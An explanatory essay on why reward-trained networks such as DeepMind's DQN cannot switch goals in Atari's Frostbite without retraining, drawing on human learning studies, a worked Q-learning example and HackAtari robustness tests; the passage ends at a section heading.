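# Why trained neural networks need retraining for new goals, and what it takes to do without it

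## The Frostbite example and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program acts, receives a number after each action, and changes in small steps so that its later actions earn a larger total. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play video games and board games better than the best people. Such a program can usually pursue only the goal it practised, and needs more training to pursue a different goal in the same game. People who know a game seem to need far less, and the best-known illustration of this difference is the old video game Frostbite.

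Frostbite came out in 1983 for the Atari home console. The player steers a figure who has to build an igloo within a time limit. Ice floes drift left and right across open water. Each jump onto a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Once the igloo is complete, the figure has to reach it to finish the level. Fish are worth extra points. Falling into the water is fatal, and so are the geese, bears, crabs and clams.

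*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) lists eleven other goals a person could pursue in Frostbite: get the lowest possible score; finish as close as possible to 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 points without going over; narrowly beat a friend in the next seat; stay alive as long as possible; die as quickly as possible; finish each level just before the character freezes; reach the furthest level, whatever the score; find hidden surprises left by the programmers; collect as many fish as possible; touch every ice floe on the screen exactly once; and teach a friend to play. Someone who has played for fifteen minutes understands all of these goals and could probably make a fair attempt at most of them straight away.

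### Environment, goal, reward, policy

An agent is the person or program that acts. Its environment is the world or game it acts in, which consists of the possible states, the available actions, and the rules by which actions change states. In Frostbite, a state includes the positions of the figure, the floes and the bears, along with the score, the time left and how much of the igloo is built. The actions are joystick moves. Researchers often write the rules as P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s.

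A goal is what counts as success in an environment, and one environment can have many goals. A reward function expresses a goal by giving each step a number, and the agent's task is to maximize the sum of those numbers. For the ordinary game, the reward at each step is the points gained at that step. Reversing the sign makes the goal the lowest score. With a reward of +1 for every moment alive, the goal is to survive as long as possible, and with −1 it is to die as quickly as possible. The reward function for the 300-point goal is slightly more complicated. The agent gets no reward during play. At the end, it gets the final score as its reward if that score is 300 or less, and a large penalty if it is more. A game that ends on 320 points therefore fails, although it would beat a 290-point game under the ordinary reward function.

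Some of the eleven goals fit the scheme less easily. Touching every floe exactly once depends on which floes the figure has already visited, so the agent must remember them or the state must include them. Beating a friend narrowly requires the state to include the friend's score. Teaching involves a pupil, and no reward for joystick moves alone can express it. Lake and colleagues later described their variants of Frostbite as "identical except for the reward function", which is true of most of the goals but hardly of teaching, the last on the list.

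Some reward functions for the same goal are also easier to learn from than others. Frostbite awards points for every active floe, so a learning program gets useful feedback long before it finishes its first igloo. Lake and colleagues pointed out that if the game awarded points only for completed levels, the program would have to act at random until it built an igloo by accident.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. A neural network's policy depends on its weights, the numbers that determine what output it gives for each input. Training sets the weights through a very long series of small adjustments. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, so the network keeps applying the same policy. Retraining means training the network further on a new task, which changes the weights.

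### The deep Q-network of 2015

Lake and colleagues were discussing the deep Q-network (DQN), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in February 2015. Its input was the picture on the screen, and its output was one number for each possible action. That number, written Q(s, a), estimates the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then playing as well as possible. Researchers call Q a value function. The DQN's policy was to prefer the action with the highest Q. The reward in training was the game score, so the network learned to estimate future points.

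The researchers used one network design for 49 Atari games but trained a separate network from scratch for each game. The networks matched or beat a professional human games tester on 29 of them. Each network trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, while the professional had roughly two hours of practice per game. The program also stored its experience and went back over each frame about eight more times.

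On Frostbite all this training achieved little. Lake and colleagues put the DQN at less than 10% of human performance, which was generous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the raw scores, from a test that varied the starting point so that a program could not succeed by memorising one long sequence of moves. Random play earned 66.4 points, the human 4,202.8 and the DQN 157.4. The usual scale, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* defines it, puts random play at 0% and the human at 100%. On that scale the DQN's result is

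100 × (157.4 − 66.4) / (4,202.8 − 66.4) ≈ 2.2%.

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the 2016 article with two others, then tried Frostbite after each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after no more than twenty. The professional had averaged 4,335 over thirty sessions. Two players are a very small sample, their single scores are being compared with an average, and the article calls the experiments informal. Still, the gap between twenty minutes and 924 hours is so wide that a more careful study would be unlikely to close it.

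These scores are out of date as evidence of what machines can do. By 2016, improved versions of the DQN had reached 83% and 96% of the professional's Frostbite score, although one of them was still at 19% after 116 hours of play. *Agent57* (2020) introduced a program that beat the human benchmark across the Atari games, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists a Frostbite score of 541,280. Programs also need less practice than they did. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 after 90 billion frames with a newer program after 200 million, the same number the DQN had, and the newer program is ahead on several games. These improvements don't help with the eleven goals, because the newer programs also learned to maximise the score.

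### What Lake and colleagues claimed

Lake and colleagues granted that a single network can learn several tasks on the same inputs and adapt its output to whichever goal someone specifies. But they wrote that networks "require substantial training or reconfiguration to add new tasks", while people need little or none. They also wrote that changing the DQN's goals, or merely the colours on the screen, would have "devastating consequences on performance if the network is not retrained".

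They tested neither people nor the DQN on the new goals. They call it a conjecture that a competent player can switch goals with almost no further learning, and it is persuasive mostly because it matches the reader's sense of what playing a game is like. Their argument about the DQN rests on how the program works. It had no input for a new goal, so without retraining it would keep playing for points. When the article appeared in a journal alongside other researchers' commentaries, Lake (2017), in *Building machines that learn and think like people*, still held that people build models of the world quickly and reconfigure them for new tasks "without having to retrain".

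### A new goal, a new appearance, new rules

The remark about the DQN lumps together changes to the colours and changes to the goals, and a third kind of change, to the rules, is often confused with them. A new goal changes only the reward function, as when someone plays Frostbite to lose. A new appearance changes only the picture, as when white floes become green. New rules change P, so that the same action has different results, as it would if the floes stood still.

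These changes are worth distinguishing because a network's failure under one is little evidence of how it would handle the others. If a network plays badly when the floes turn green, its perception of the game is fragile. Another network might recognise floes of any colour and predict their drift perfectly, yet have no way to aim for 300 points. Later tests of Atari agents, such as those in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), mostly alter appearance and rules, so they provide only indirect evidence about goals.

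Ordinary speech adds to the confusion, since "the rules of a game" usually include how to win it. Lake and colleagues mentioned variants of the board game Go played on larger boards, on boards that wrap round into a ring, and on a map of the English city of Milton Keynes, all of which change the environment. First Capture Go, in which the first player to capture a stone wins, keeps the usual board and stones but changes the goal, although most people would call that a change of rules. A skilled human player can adapt to either kind of change. Lake and colleagues expected that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol, would need a good deal of reprogramming and retraining for many of these variants.

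### The objection from prior experience

A reviewer of an early draft thought the comparison was unfair. People come to Frostbite after years of other games and a lifetime of experience with physical objects and animals, while the DQN starts from nothing. On this view, people and the DQN are solving different tasks, rather than the same task in different ways.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) give good evidence in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* that prior knowledge matters this much. They built a small game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then changed its pictures in several ways without changing its underlying structure or reward. They recruited 120 people for each version and gave them no instructions about the aim. The original took players 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 minutes when the objects and ladders were plain coloured blocks and 20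 minutes when every familiar visual cue was hidden. In that last version, the average number of deaths rose from about 3 to 40, and many players gave up. In a simpler game, changing the pictures doubled the time people needed, from about one minute to two. A reinforcement learning program took about four million actions on that simpler game with either set of pictures, because it had no expectations about ladders or flames to begin with.

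Lake and colleagues accepted the objection and said that it restated their own point. People never start from scratch, and engineers have to work out what form the prior knowledge takes and how a machine could get it. They took no firm position on how much of it is inborn, but they doubted that training an ordinary network on many related tasks would be enough. *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* (2017), one of the journal commentaries, defends the idea that networks could learn such knowledge for themselves. Early results from training on related tasks were modest. After learning to imitate expert programs on 13 Atari games, one network could reach scores in one or two million frames of a new game that might have taken an untrained DQN four or five million. That is still about five to nine hours of play, while a person needs a few minutes.

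The objection is stronger against the comparison of learning speeds than against the point about goals. By the end of its training, the DQN had played Frostbite for far longer than the people it was compared with, so a lack of experience with the game cannot explain why it is unable to aim for 300 points. A different version of the objection does apply to the point about goals. Throughout their lives, people pursue different goals in the same surroundings, such as making breakfast and looking for lost keys in the same kitchen, whereas the DQN only ever had one goal. Perhaps it lacked practice at switching goals, which training could in principle supply.

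### Where a new goal can enter

A new goal has to get into a system somewhere, and there are three places for it.

One way to give a network a new goal is to write a new reward function and train the network again, which changes its weights. This is the only way for the DQN, and at 2015 learning speeds it could take hundreds of hours of play for each goal on the list.

A designer can give the network its goal, such as a target score, through an extra input and train it on many different targets. Someone can then ask for 300 points in one game and 1,000 in another without changing the weights. But the network must have learned beforehand how to respond to that input, and an input designed for target scores can't express a goal like "touch every floe once".

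A system can also plan for a new goal when the goal arrives. It uses a model of how the game behaves to predict where different sequences of jumps would lead, rates each predicted outcome by the new goal, and acts on the best one. Lake and colleagues found it hard to imagine how else a person could switch goals so readily, since the same model works with any reward function. The method needs an accurate model and takes time, especially when the model is complicated, and in Frostbite the floes keep moving while the player plans.

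## How quickly people take up new goals, and what it costs them

Lake and colleagues conjectured that a competent player can switch goals with almost no further learning. Psychologists have not tested this on the eleven Frostbite goals, but they have measured how fast people learn an unfamiliar game, how well they carry out new instructions, and what they do when the rewards change in a familiar place. The results mostly support the conjecture. They also suggest that people do part of the work before they are given the new goal, and that they often reuse an old solution when a better one is available.

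### Fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar game

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded how people improve at Atari games they have never played. They recruited 71 people online for Frostbite and 18 or 19 for each of three other games, Venture, Amidar and Stargunner. The players knew which keys to use and that higher scores would earn a larger bonus, but they had to work out the rest. They played for at least 15 minutes.

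Their scores rose above random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes they reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester in three of the four games and were approaching it in Amidar. The curves somewhat overstate the players' performance, since each point is the best score a player has had so far, whereas the tester's figure is an average over twenty games. This matters less in the comparison with a network, where the gap is larger. In every game, the players took only a few minutes to pass the score that an improved version of the DQN reached after 115 hours of play, and in Frostbite and Venture they passed its 920-hour score too. The researchers had picked those two games because people do better at them than the fully trained network, and the other two because the network does better.

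They then changed what Frostbite players saw or knew before their first game:

| Condition | Players | Mean score in first game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched a good player for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the original manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Blurring the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite made no detectable difference, and Tsividis and colleagues concluded that knowing about specific objects does little to help a beginner. That seems too strong, because the blurred game still showed recognisable water, ice and igloos, which are probably the most useful clues on the screen. When Dubey and colleagues hid every familiar cue in their own game, players took about eleven times as long.

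The manual is more relevant to the question of goals because it gave readers the aim of the game, along with a rough account of the rules, including what the objects do. In their first game, they scored about five times as much as untutored players, a level that normally took more than five minutes of play to reach. Watching a video also helped, but viewers may have simply copied the moves, which the manual's readers could not do. The researchers took the manual's effect as a hint that people build a model of the game and use it to play, but the readers may have gained mainly from knowing the aim.

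### Right on the first trial

People often follow new instructions without practice, which psychologists call rapid instructed task learning. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* gives the example of tapping your right foot whenever you see the letter *x* on a page, which most readers could do although they have probably never done it before.

*Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024), a review of how people direct their own behaviour, describes an experiment by Cole and colleagues on how quickly people take up new goals. They built tasks from stimuli, rules and responses that could be combined in any way. For example, someone who had practised a rule with one response might then have to use it with another. Each new combination was a new task with familiar parts, and people responded correctly even on the first trial.

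Learning the same kind of rule by trial and error takes longer. Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge (2024), in *Initial learning in the brain*, cite an experiment in which people learned which button went with which picture. Those who learned by trial and error needed three times as much practice to reach the same level as those who had received instructions. The gap between people and macaques is larger. Caselli and Chelazzi (2011), in *Does the Macaque Monkey Provide a Good Model for Studying Human Executive Control?*, taught two simple sorting tasks to eight people and two monkeys. The people needed a verbal explanation and one short block of practice, while the monkeys needed several training sessions on each of four sets of pictures and still made far more mistakes.

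An instruction can start to affect behaviour before anyone has acted on it. *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks* describes an experiment by Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran in which people responded to a symbol in the middle of the screen and ignored its neighbours. Each block had new symbols and new instructions. Even on the first trial of a block, neighbours assigned to the wrong response interfered with the right one. Fregni and colleagues list many other studies in which a rule that people had heard but never used disrupted their performance on a later task that required something different.

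First-trial success depends on some preparation. *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* (Baumann and Ruge, 2025) explains the usual theory that people first hold an instruction as a statement and then have to convert it into something they can act on. People also get better at this with practice. In *Learning the Abstract General Task Structure in a Rapidly Changing Task Content* (Pereg, Harpaz and colleagues, 2021), people received two new rules at a time in a long series of short blocks. Their responses became faster over the experiment even though the rules kept changing, because they had learned how a block generally works.

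A more serious limit of these experiments is that they don't show that people can find a policy for themselves when they know only the goal. "Press left when you see a house" is a small policy that the person only has to carry out, whereas a goal such as "Finish on 300 points" requires them to find the actions that achieve it. Instructed learning does show that people can adopt a new policy within seconds of being told it, which the DQN can't do.

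### New prices and old choices

A trading game comes closer to that. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, asked 38 people to collect gems from one of four cities. Each city held fixed numbers of three kinds of gem, and the prices changed from trial to trial. The profit was

profit = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃,

where w stands for the prices and φ for the numbers of gems in the chosen city. The prices are a reward function, so a new list of prices is a new goal in an unchanged environment.

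During training, two of the cities were always the best choices. The researchers then introduced price lists that made the other two cities best, and stopped telling people how much they had earned. For example, one city held 120, 50 and 110 gems of the three kinds, and another held 90, 80 and 190. At the training prices of $1, −$1 and $0, the first city was worth $70 and the second $10. At the new prices of $1, −$1 and $1, the first was worth $180 and the second $200.

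On 69% of the new trials, people stuck to the two cities that had served them well before. On 93% of those trials, they picked whichever of the two paid more at the new prices, so they were evaluating their old solutions by the new goal.

This was a sensible way to play, because in this design it reduced earnings only slightly. The better old city earned 80, 160, 180 and 240 on the four new price lists, and the best city overall earned 90, 180, 200 and 250. Someone who always chose the better old city would average 165, against a maximum of 180. The players averaged 147, and random choice would have averaged 77. If reuse had reduced earnings more, people might have searched more widely. Forgetting may also have contributed, because the people who remembered the neglected cities least accurately tended to stick with the familiar ones.

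Tomov, Schulz and Gershman had already found this kind of reuse in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (2021). Participants made two choices in a row for rewards that depended on several features, and the value of those features changed between tasks. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* summarises the result as people applying policies learned earlier to new situations. According to Hall-McMaster and colleagues, a minority instead behaved as if they had learned that similar tasks have similar best actions.

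### Rehearsing goals in advance

A choice in the trading game took one step, but a new goal in a maze or a video game usually needs a long series of actions, which take time to work out from scratch. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people often work out such actions in advance. For example, someone walking to a café may pass a grocer's shop and later, while remembering the walk, imagine turning off towards it. If they need groceries the following week, they already know where to turn.

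The researchers call this theory Multitask Preplay, and they wrote it as a learning program. The program has a network that estimates Q(s, a, g), the total reward to expect from action a in state s when the goal is g. It learns as follows:

1. It recalls a stretch of real experience in pursuit of goal g, and trains on it.
2. At each state along the way, it picks another goal g′ that was within reach.
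3. It simulates a short run from that state, usually choosing the action with the highest value of α Q(s, a, g) + α′ Q(s, a, g′). The two weightings, α and α′, steer the run towards g′ while letting it return to g when there is nothing more to gain from g′.
4. It trains the network on the simulated run, both for g′ and for g.

When g′ later becomes the real goal, the network already has values for it, so the program can act on them without further planning or practice.

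Carvalho and colleagues ran maze experiments, each with 100 people, to see whether people do something similar. Players moved a red triangle through a maze to collect an object. They practised until they had reached each training object eight times, then had one attempt at an object they had never gone for. Each player did this in four mazes, which were rotated copies of one another.

In the first experiment, the new object lay near a training object, and players could reach it by a familiar route or a shorter new one. They consistently reached it, and on average they reused much of a familiar route on 62% of trials, although it was longer. They also made their first move sooner when they reused a route, by roughly a fifth if the published logarithms are natural. If they had been planning the whole route on the spot, they should have taken longer to start on a longer one.

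The second experiment opened a shortcut after training. The old route took 61 steps and the shortcut 55. Players still reused the old one on 63% of trials. This was also the clearest comparison with other programs:

- Three programs that learned only from real journeys almost always failed. A network with the goal as an extra input never reached the new object. One that stored predictions about landmarks succeeded 8% of the time, and one that treated places it had passed through as if they had been goals succeeded 6% of the time. None of them had ever travelled the last stretch to the object.
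- Programs that searched for a route when the test began did find the object, but they reused the old route less than people did. Breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route, never reused it, and depth-first search did so on 39% of trials.
- Multitask Preplay reached the object 98% of the time and reused the old route on 99.5% of trials.

According to the article, people match Multitask Preplay best. That is true of their success, but their 63% reuse rate is closer to depth-first search's 39% than to Multitask Preplay's 99.5%. Perhaps each person sometimes relies on rehearsal and sometimes plans afresh, or some people rely on rehearsal while others plan afresh. We can't tell which from the reuse rates, so much of the case for rehearsal rests on response times.

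Two more experiments compared how soon players made their first move from different starting points. In one, players started either partway along a familiar route, 56 steps from the new object, or in an unfamiliar part of the maze, only 44 steps away. They moved about 6% sooner from the familiar place. In the other, the distances were equal, and the familiar starting point was where a player would have to leave the old route. Players again moved sooner from there, by roughly 10% to 16%, although they had never taken the path ahead. The theory predicts this, since they would have rehearsed the turn. But people may also need a moment to get their bearings in an unfamiliar part of a maze, whatever they have rehearsed, and the design doesn't rule that out.

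Players often knew during training which object would be on the test, so they had a good reason to think about it in advance. But the effects were just as large in some versions that kept the test object secret. One of these used a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, in which players practised with a map of the whole world and took the test with a view of only their immediate surroundings. The typical player reused an old route on three of the four maps, whether or not they had known the test object in advance.

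Multitask Preplay has shown some promise as a method for machines. Carvalho and colleagues trained it on up to 512 worlds of the Minecraft-like game and tested it on 10,000 new ones. It did better than an otherwise similar program that used the same amount of simulation entirely on the main goal. The advantage depends on worlds where useful things tend to occur together, and performance fell when the researchers scattered the objects at random. The program also rehearsed with a perfect simulator, which people don't have.

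If the theory is right, comparisons between people and networks should account for imagined rehearsal. This rehearsal is a form of training, and in the program it changes the weights. A person who takes up a new goal without practice may already have trained for it in imagination.

### When the rules change instead of the rewards

People seem to cope better with new rewards than with new rules. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a single task. The study was mainly about drinking, but one group of 130 light drinkers looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment. They first learned which of four routes through ten connected places paid best. They then spent nine trials in the later places only, where either the rewards or the connections between places had changed. Finally, they returned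 to the start and chose a route. To choose well, they had to combine what they had just learned about the end of the route with what they remembered about its beginning.

After a change in rewards, many players switched to the new best route. After a change in connections, they switched no more often than players in a control condition, who had no reason to switch. In earlier experiments of this design, people adjusted somewhat to changed connections, though less than to changed rewards.

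One explanation is that people store where each choice eventually leads, instead of working through every step again when they decide. This stored summary works with any set of rewards, but it goes out of date when the connections change. Musial and colleagues prefer a version of this explanation, but they arrived at it only by exploring the data afterwards, and they couldn't rule out the simpler possibility that people learn about rewards faster than about connections.

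People can also learn whether to keep goals and rules apart. *Generalizing to generalize* reports three navigation experiments that separated where a player should go from how the controls worked. In some versions the controls gave a clue to where the reward was, and in others they didn't. People adapted to this by carrying the two kinds of knowledge over to new situations together or separately. So people can separate the goal from the environment when it helps, but they don't always do so.

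### Switching costs, habits and missed analogies

People slow down and make more mistakes when they switch between tasks, even two they know well. The eight people in Caselli and Chelazzi's experiment turned a lever left or right according to the colour of a bar in one task and its tilt in the other. A symbol announced the task at least a second and a half before the bar appeared. People still responded 29 milliseconds more slowly after a switch than after a repeat, and made mistakes on 3.2 percentage points more of the trials. When the two tasks alternated unpredictably, even responses on repeat trials were 51 milliseconds slower than in a block with only one task. These delays are small next to the average response time of 644 milliseconds, and eight people are a small sample, but Badre reports that the effects of switching appear reliably across many experiments.

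In his explanation, people can do a new task at the first attempt because they build it out of parts they already have. But if tasks are built this way, different tasks will share parts and compete for them, which makes it harder to keep two tasks separate. Someone who talks while writing a text message may say a word they meant to type, because speaking and typing draw on the same store of words.

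Habits are a different problem. Psychologists test for a habit by making an outcome worthless and checking whether the person keeps working for it. Unlocking a phone for no particular reason is an everyday example of an action that no longer serves a goal. Surroundings can also make behaviour more habitual. Musial and colleagues gave their task to 520 people, half of them in a virtual bar with drinks as the reward. People in the bar seemed to rely more on what had been rewarded before and less on their knowledge of where each route led. This was as true of light drinkers as of heavy ones, which the researchers had not expected.

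People also fail to notice when a solution they remember applies to a new problem. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in the early 1980s, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They were then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most people didn't make the connection until the experimenters hinted that the story might help, and with the hint most of them solved the problem.

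People also make the opposite mistake of carrying over something that doesn't fit. Badre describes an experiment in which people had learned when to store a piece of information in memory and when to use it. They applied the same routine to a new task that called for a different one, and performed less efficiently as a result.

### What "at will" means for people

People can take up a new goal at will only in the sense that they can start on it once they understand it, without practising first, and usually do reasonably well. They tend to reuse a solution they already have, and they do best when the new goal draws on skills they have learned and the world still works as it did before. The evidence is also less independent than you might assume from the number of studies, because Samuel Gershman co-wrote the Frostbite article and the Atari, trading, maze and apartment studies.

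A person's brain may change before they can pursue a new goal, so it is more useful to ask whether a machine can reach a goal it has never practised than whether it learned anything in the process.

Finishing Frostbite on exactly 300 points would be a harder test of people than any of these. A maze player can see the other objects while going for the first one, and so can rehearse reaching them, but someone playing an ordinary game of Frostbite has no reason to imagine stopping at 300. If people can do it on their first attempt, they probably have to plan most of it during that game.

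## Why a policy trained for one goal does not serve another

To plan for 300 points during the game, a player has to know what each jump will lead to. The DQN doesn't store this knowledge in a form it could plan with. It has learned to estimate how much reward will follow each action, and each estimate combines the action's effects in the game with the reward the game gives for them. Because the network doesn't store the two separately, nobody can change the goal without changing the weights.

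### How the reward gets into every value

The DQN learns by a method called Q-learning. In the simplest version, the program keeps a table with one value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. Each time it acts, it receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Frostbite has too many possible screens for a table, so the DQN uses a network and adjusts its weights to shrink the difference in the brackets.

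The reward appears only once in this formula, but it enters the value of the action that earned it, which enters the value of the action before that, and so on back to the start of the game. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines every value with respect to one reward function and one policy. In Q-learning, that policy is the one that is best for the training reward. The old values are therefore wrong for a new goal in two ways, because they add up the wrong rewards and are based on the wrong behaviour after each action.

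A corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, is small enough to work through. The agent steps left or right, and the game ends when it reaches square 1 or square 5. Entering square 5 earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning settles on these values:

| Square | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

A step right from square 4 earns 1 at once. A step right from square 3 earns nothing but leads to square 4, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A step left from square 3 leads to square 2, where the agent's best option is to turn round, which is worth 0.81, so the step left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

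Suppose the reward moves to square 1. The correct values for square 3 become 0.9 for left and 0.729 for right, but the table still holds the old values, which favour right in every square. An agent that starts on square 2, next to the new reward, walks three steps the other way and ends the game with no reward. The corridor has not changed, and a person familiar with it would turn left.

More training can correct the table, but only if the agent sometimes takes the action with the lower value. The value of stepping right from square 4 falls towards 0, since that step no longer earns a reward. The other positive values are left over from the old goal, and they are calculated from one another. For example, the value of stepping left from square 4 depends on the values at square 3, which depend on those at squares 2 and 4. These values shrink with every update but never reach 0. Stepping left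 from square 2 has had a value of exactly 0 since the first round of training, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher value steps right from there and never finds the new reward. This is why Q-learning programs make some of their moves at random. Once a random move reaches square 1, the new reward spreads back through the table one square at a time. In Frostbite, it may have to spread back through hundreds of moves.

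### Why playing to lose needs new values

Getting the lowest score seems like an easier change, since it only reverses the sign of the reward function. The agent might keep its learned values and always choose the action with the lowest value. This happens to work in the corridor, because stepping left has the lower value in every square and the left end gives no reward under the original function.

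Picking the action with the lowest value to minimize the score fails in a slightly more complicated game. Suppose action A leads to a second choice, between 10 points and 0, while action B gives 4 points for certain. Without a discount, Q(A) = max(10, 0) = 10 and Q(B) = 4. An agent that picks the lower value takes B and finishes with 4 points, but the lowest possible score is 0, which it can reach only through A.

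The maximum in the update causes the problem. Q(A) is the value of A to a player who will try to win afterwards, so it doesn't reflect the 0. Training with the signs reversed gives max(−10, 0) = 0 for A and −4 for B, which puts A first. The old table still contains the 0 in its entry for the second choice. But the agent can use that entry at the first choice only with information about where A leads, which a table of values doesn't contain.

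The old values are even less able to express the goal of finishing on 300 points. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of Atari games rewritten for faster experiments, describes Frostbite's scoring. On the first level, a white floe is worth 10 points and a fish 200. Entering the finished igloo earns 160 points for each of its 15 blocks, or 2,400 in all. A player who wants 300 could step on ten white floes and catch one fish, but must then stay out of the igloo, which a player who wants a high score most needs to enter. The right move also depends on how many points the player already has, while Q estimates only the reward still to come.

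### What the network has no reason to learn

The 300-point player has to read the score on the screen, but the DQN gains almost nothing from reading it because points already won have little effect on points still to come.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the DQN as end-to-end, meaning that it has no hand-made features between the screen and the joystick. The network learns its own features, guided only by its errors in predicting reward. Training therefore favors details that improve the prediction, and the network can discard any others without increasing its error.

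The usual way of preparing Atari games for training removes more information. Delfosse and colleagues describe it as turning the picture grey, shrinking it to 84 by 84 pixels and showing the agent only the last four frames. When every floe in a Frostbite row has turned blue, the whole row turns white again, so four frames can't show which floes the player has touched. The preparation also replaces every reward with −1, 0 or +1, so a 200-point fish counts the same as a 10-point floe. An agent trained this way has no reason to learn that one fish is worth twenty floes, which a player aiming for 300 points would need to know.

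A network may still keep details it doesn't need for its current goal, and later training can use them. The claim is therefore only that nothing in training ensures the network keeps the details a future goal will require.

### Shortcuts

Reward in training also depends only on what the agent does, not on which cue it used to decide. When a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but isn't what makes it right, researchers call this shortcut learning.

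The clearest Atari example is Pong, a simple version of table tennis. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Many agents learn to position their own paddle by the opponent's. Maps of which parts of the picture influence the network don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that positioned its paddle by the ball.

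In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) exposed the shortcut by overwriting the console's memory so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball. They tested agents trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy directly instead of choosing actions by Q. The agents' average score fell from 16 in the original game to −12.6 in the altered one, on a scale from −21 (a total loss) to 21 (a perfect win). Other PPO agents that trained on the altered game from the start averaged 18.1, so it was no harder to learn.

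Blüml and colleagues then used HackAtari for a much larger test in 2025. They took agents that had trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, and ran them without further training on 32 altered versions of 17 games. Six kinds of agent played from pixels: the DQN, three of its successors (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), and PPO and IMPALA, which both train a policy directly. Other agents received information about the objects on the screen. Most of the alterations should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, the floes in Frostbite stop moving, and the enemies in Kangaroo disappear.

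The researchers also tested people on 15 of the games, each with one alteration. Players practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more, then played the altered version for 15. According to the account of the study, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, but one passage gives 134.

These are some of the scores, with the original game first and the altered one second:

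| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite: floes stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Asterix: a different hero | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |

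An alteration can also change what random play would earn, so the researchers measured the change as

[(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|,

where S and S′ are a player's scores on the original and altered games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. For Frostbite, this gives a fall of 96% for the DQN and a rise of about 480% for people.

IMPALA did best of the agents that played from pixels, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. On one of those ten, a bowling game, its raw score rose from 45 to 62, though random play scored about 90 on the altered version. People improved on 13 games, got slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man.

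The evidence from the human players is weaker than the evidence from the agents. The human players all played the altered version last, after less than half an hour with the game, so some of their improvement probably came from practice. An example of the instructions also shows that the page introducing the game described the alteration, which the agents could not learn about in advance. Neither point explains why the agents did so badly on easier games. The shortcut in Pong isn't inevitable, though, since IMPALA's score barely fell on the altered version. Its average across the altered games also stayed above the professional human level on the originals.

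Better perception solves only part of the problem. In Boxing, IMPALA dropped from 94 points to −3 when the player's boxer turned red. A PPO agent that received simple masks of the objects scored 96 in either colour, but fell to −65 when the two boxers swapped places.

These alterations change appearance and rules, but the goal is still to score points. Kangaroo comes closest to a test of goals. According to the manual, the aim is to reach a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents earned 4.5 times as many points by fighting monkeys. When the researchers removed the monkeys, the old policy scored 0, although the baby was still there and the way to it was safe. PPO agents trained without enemies from the beginning also scored 0 because they never reached the baby by accident, so this isn't purely a failure to transfer a skill. When the researchers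 started agents on different floors, sometimes close to the baby, they learned to reach it.

### Tests that change the reward

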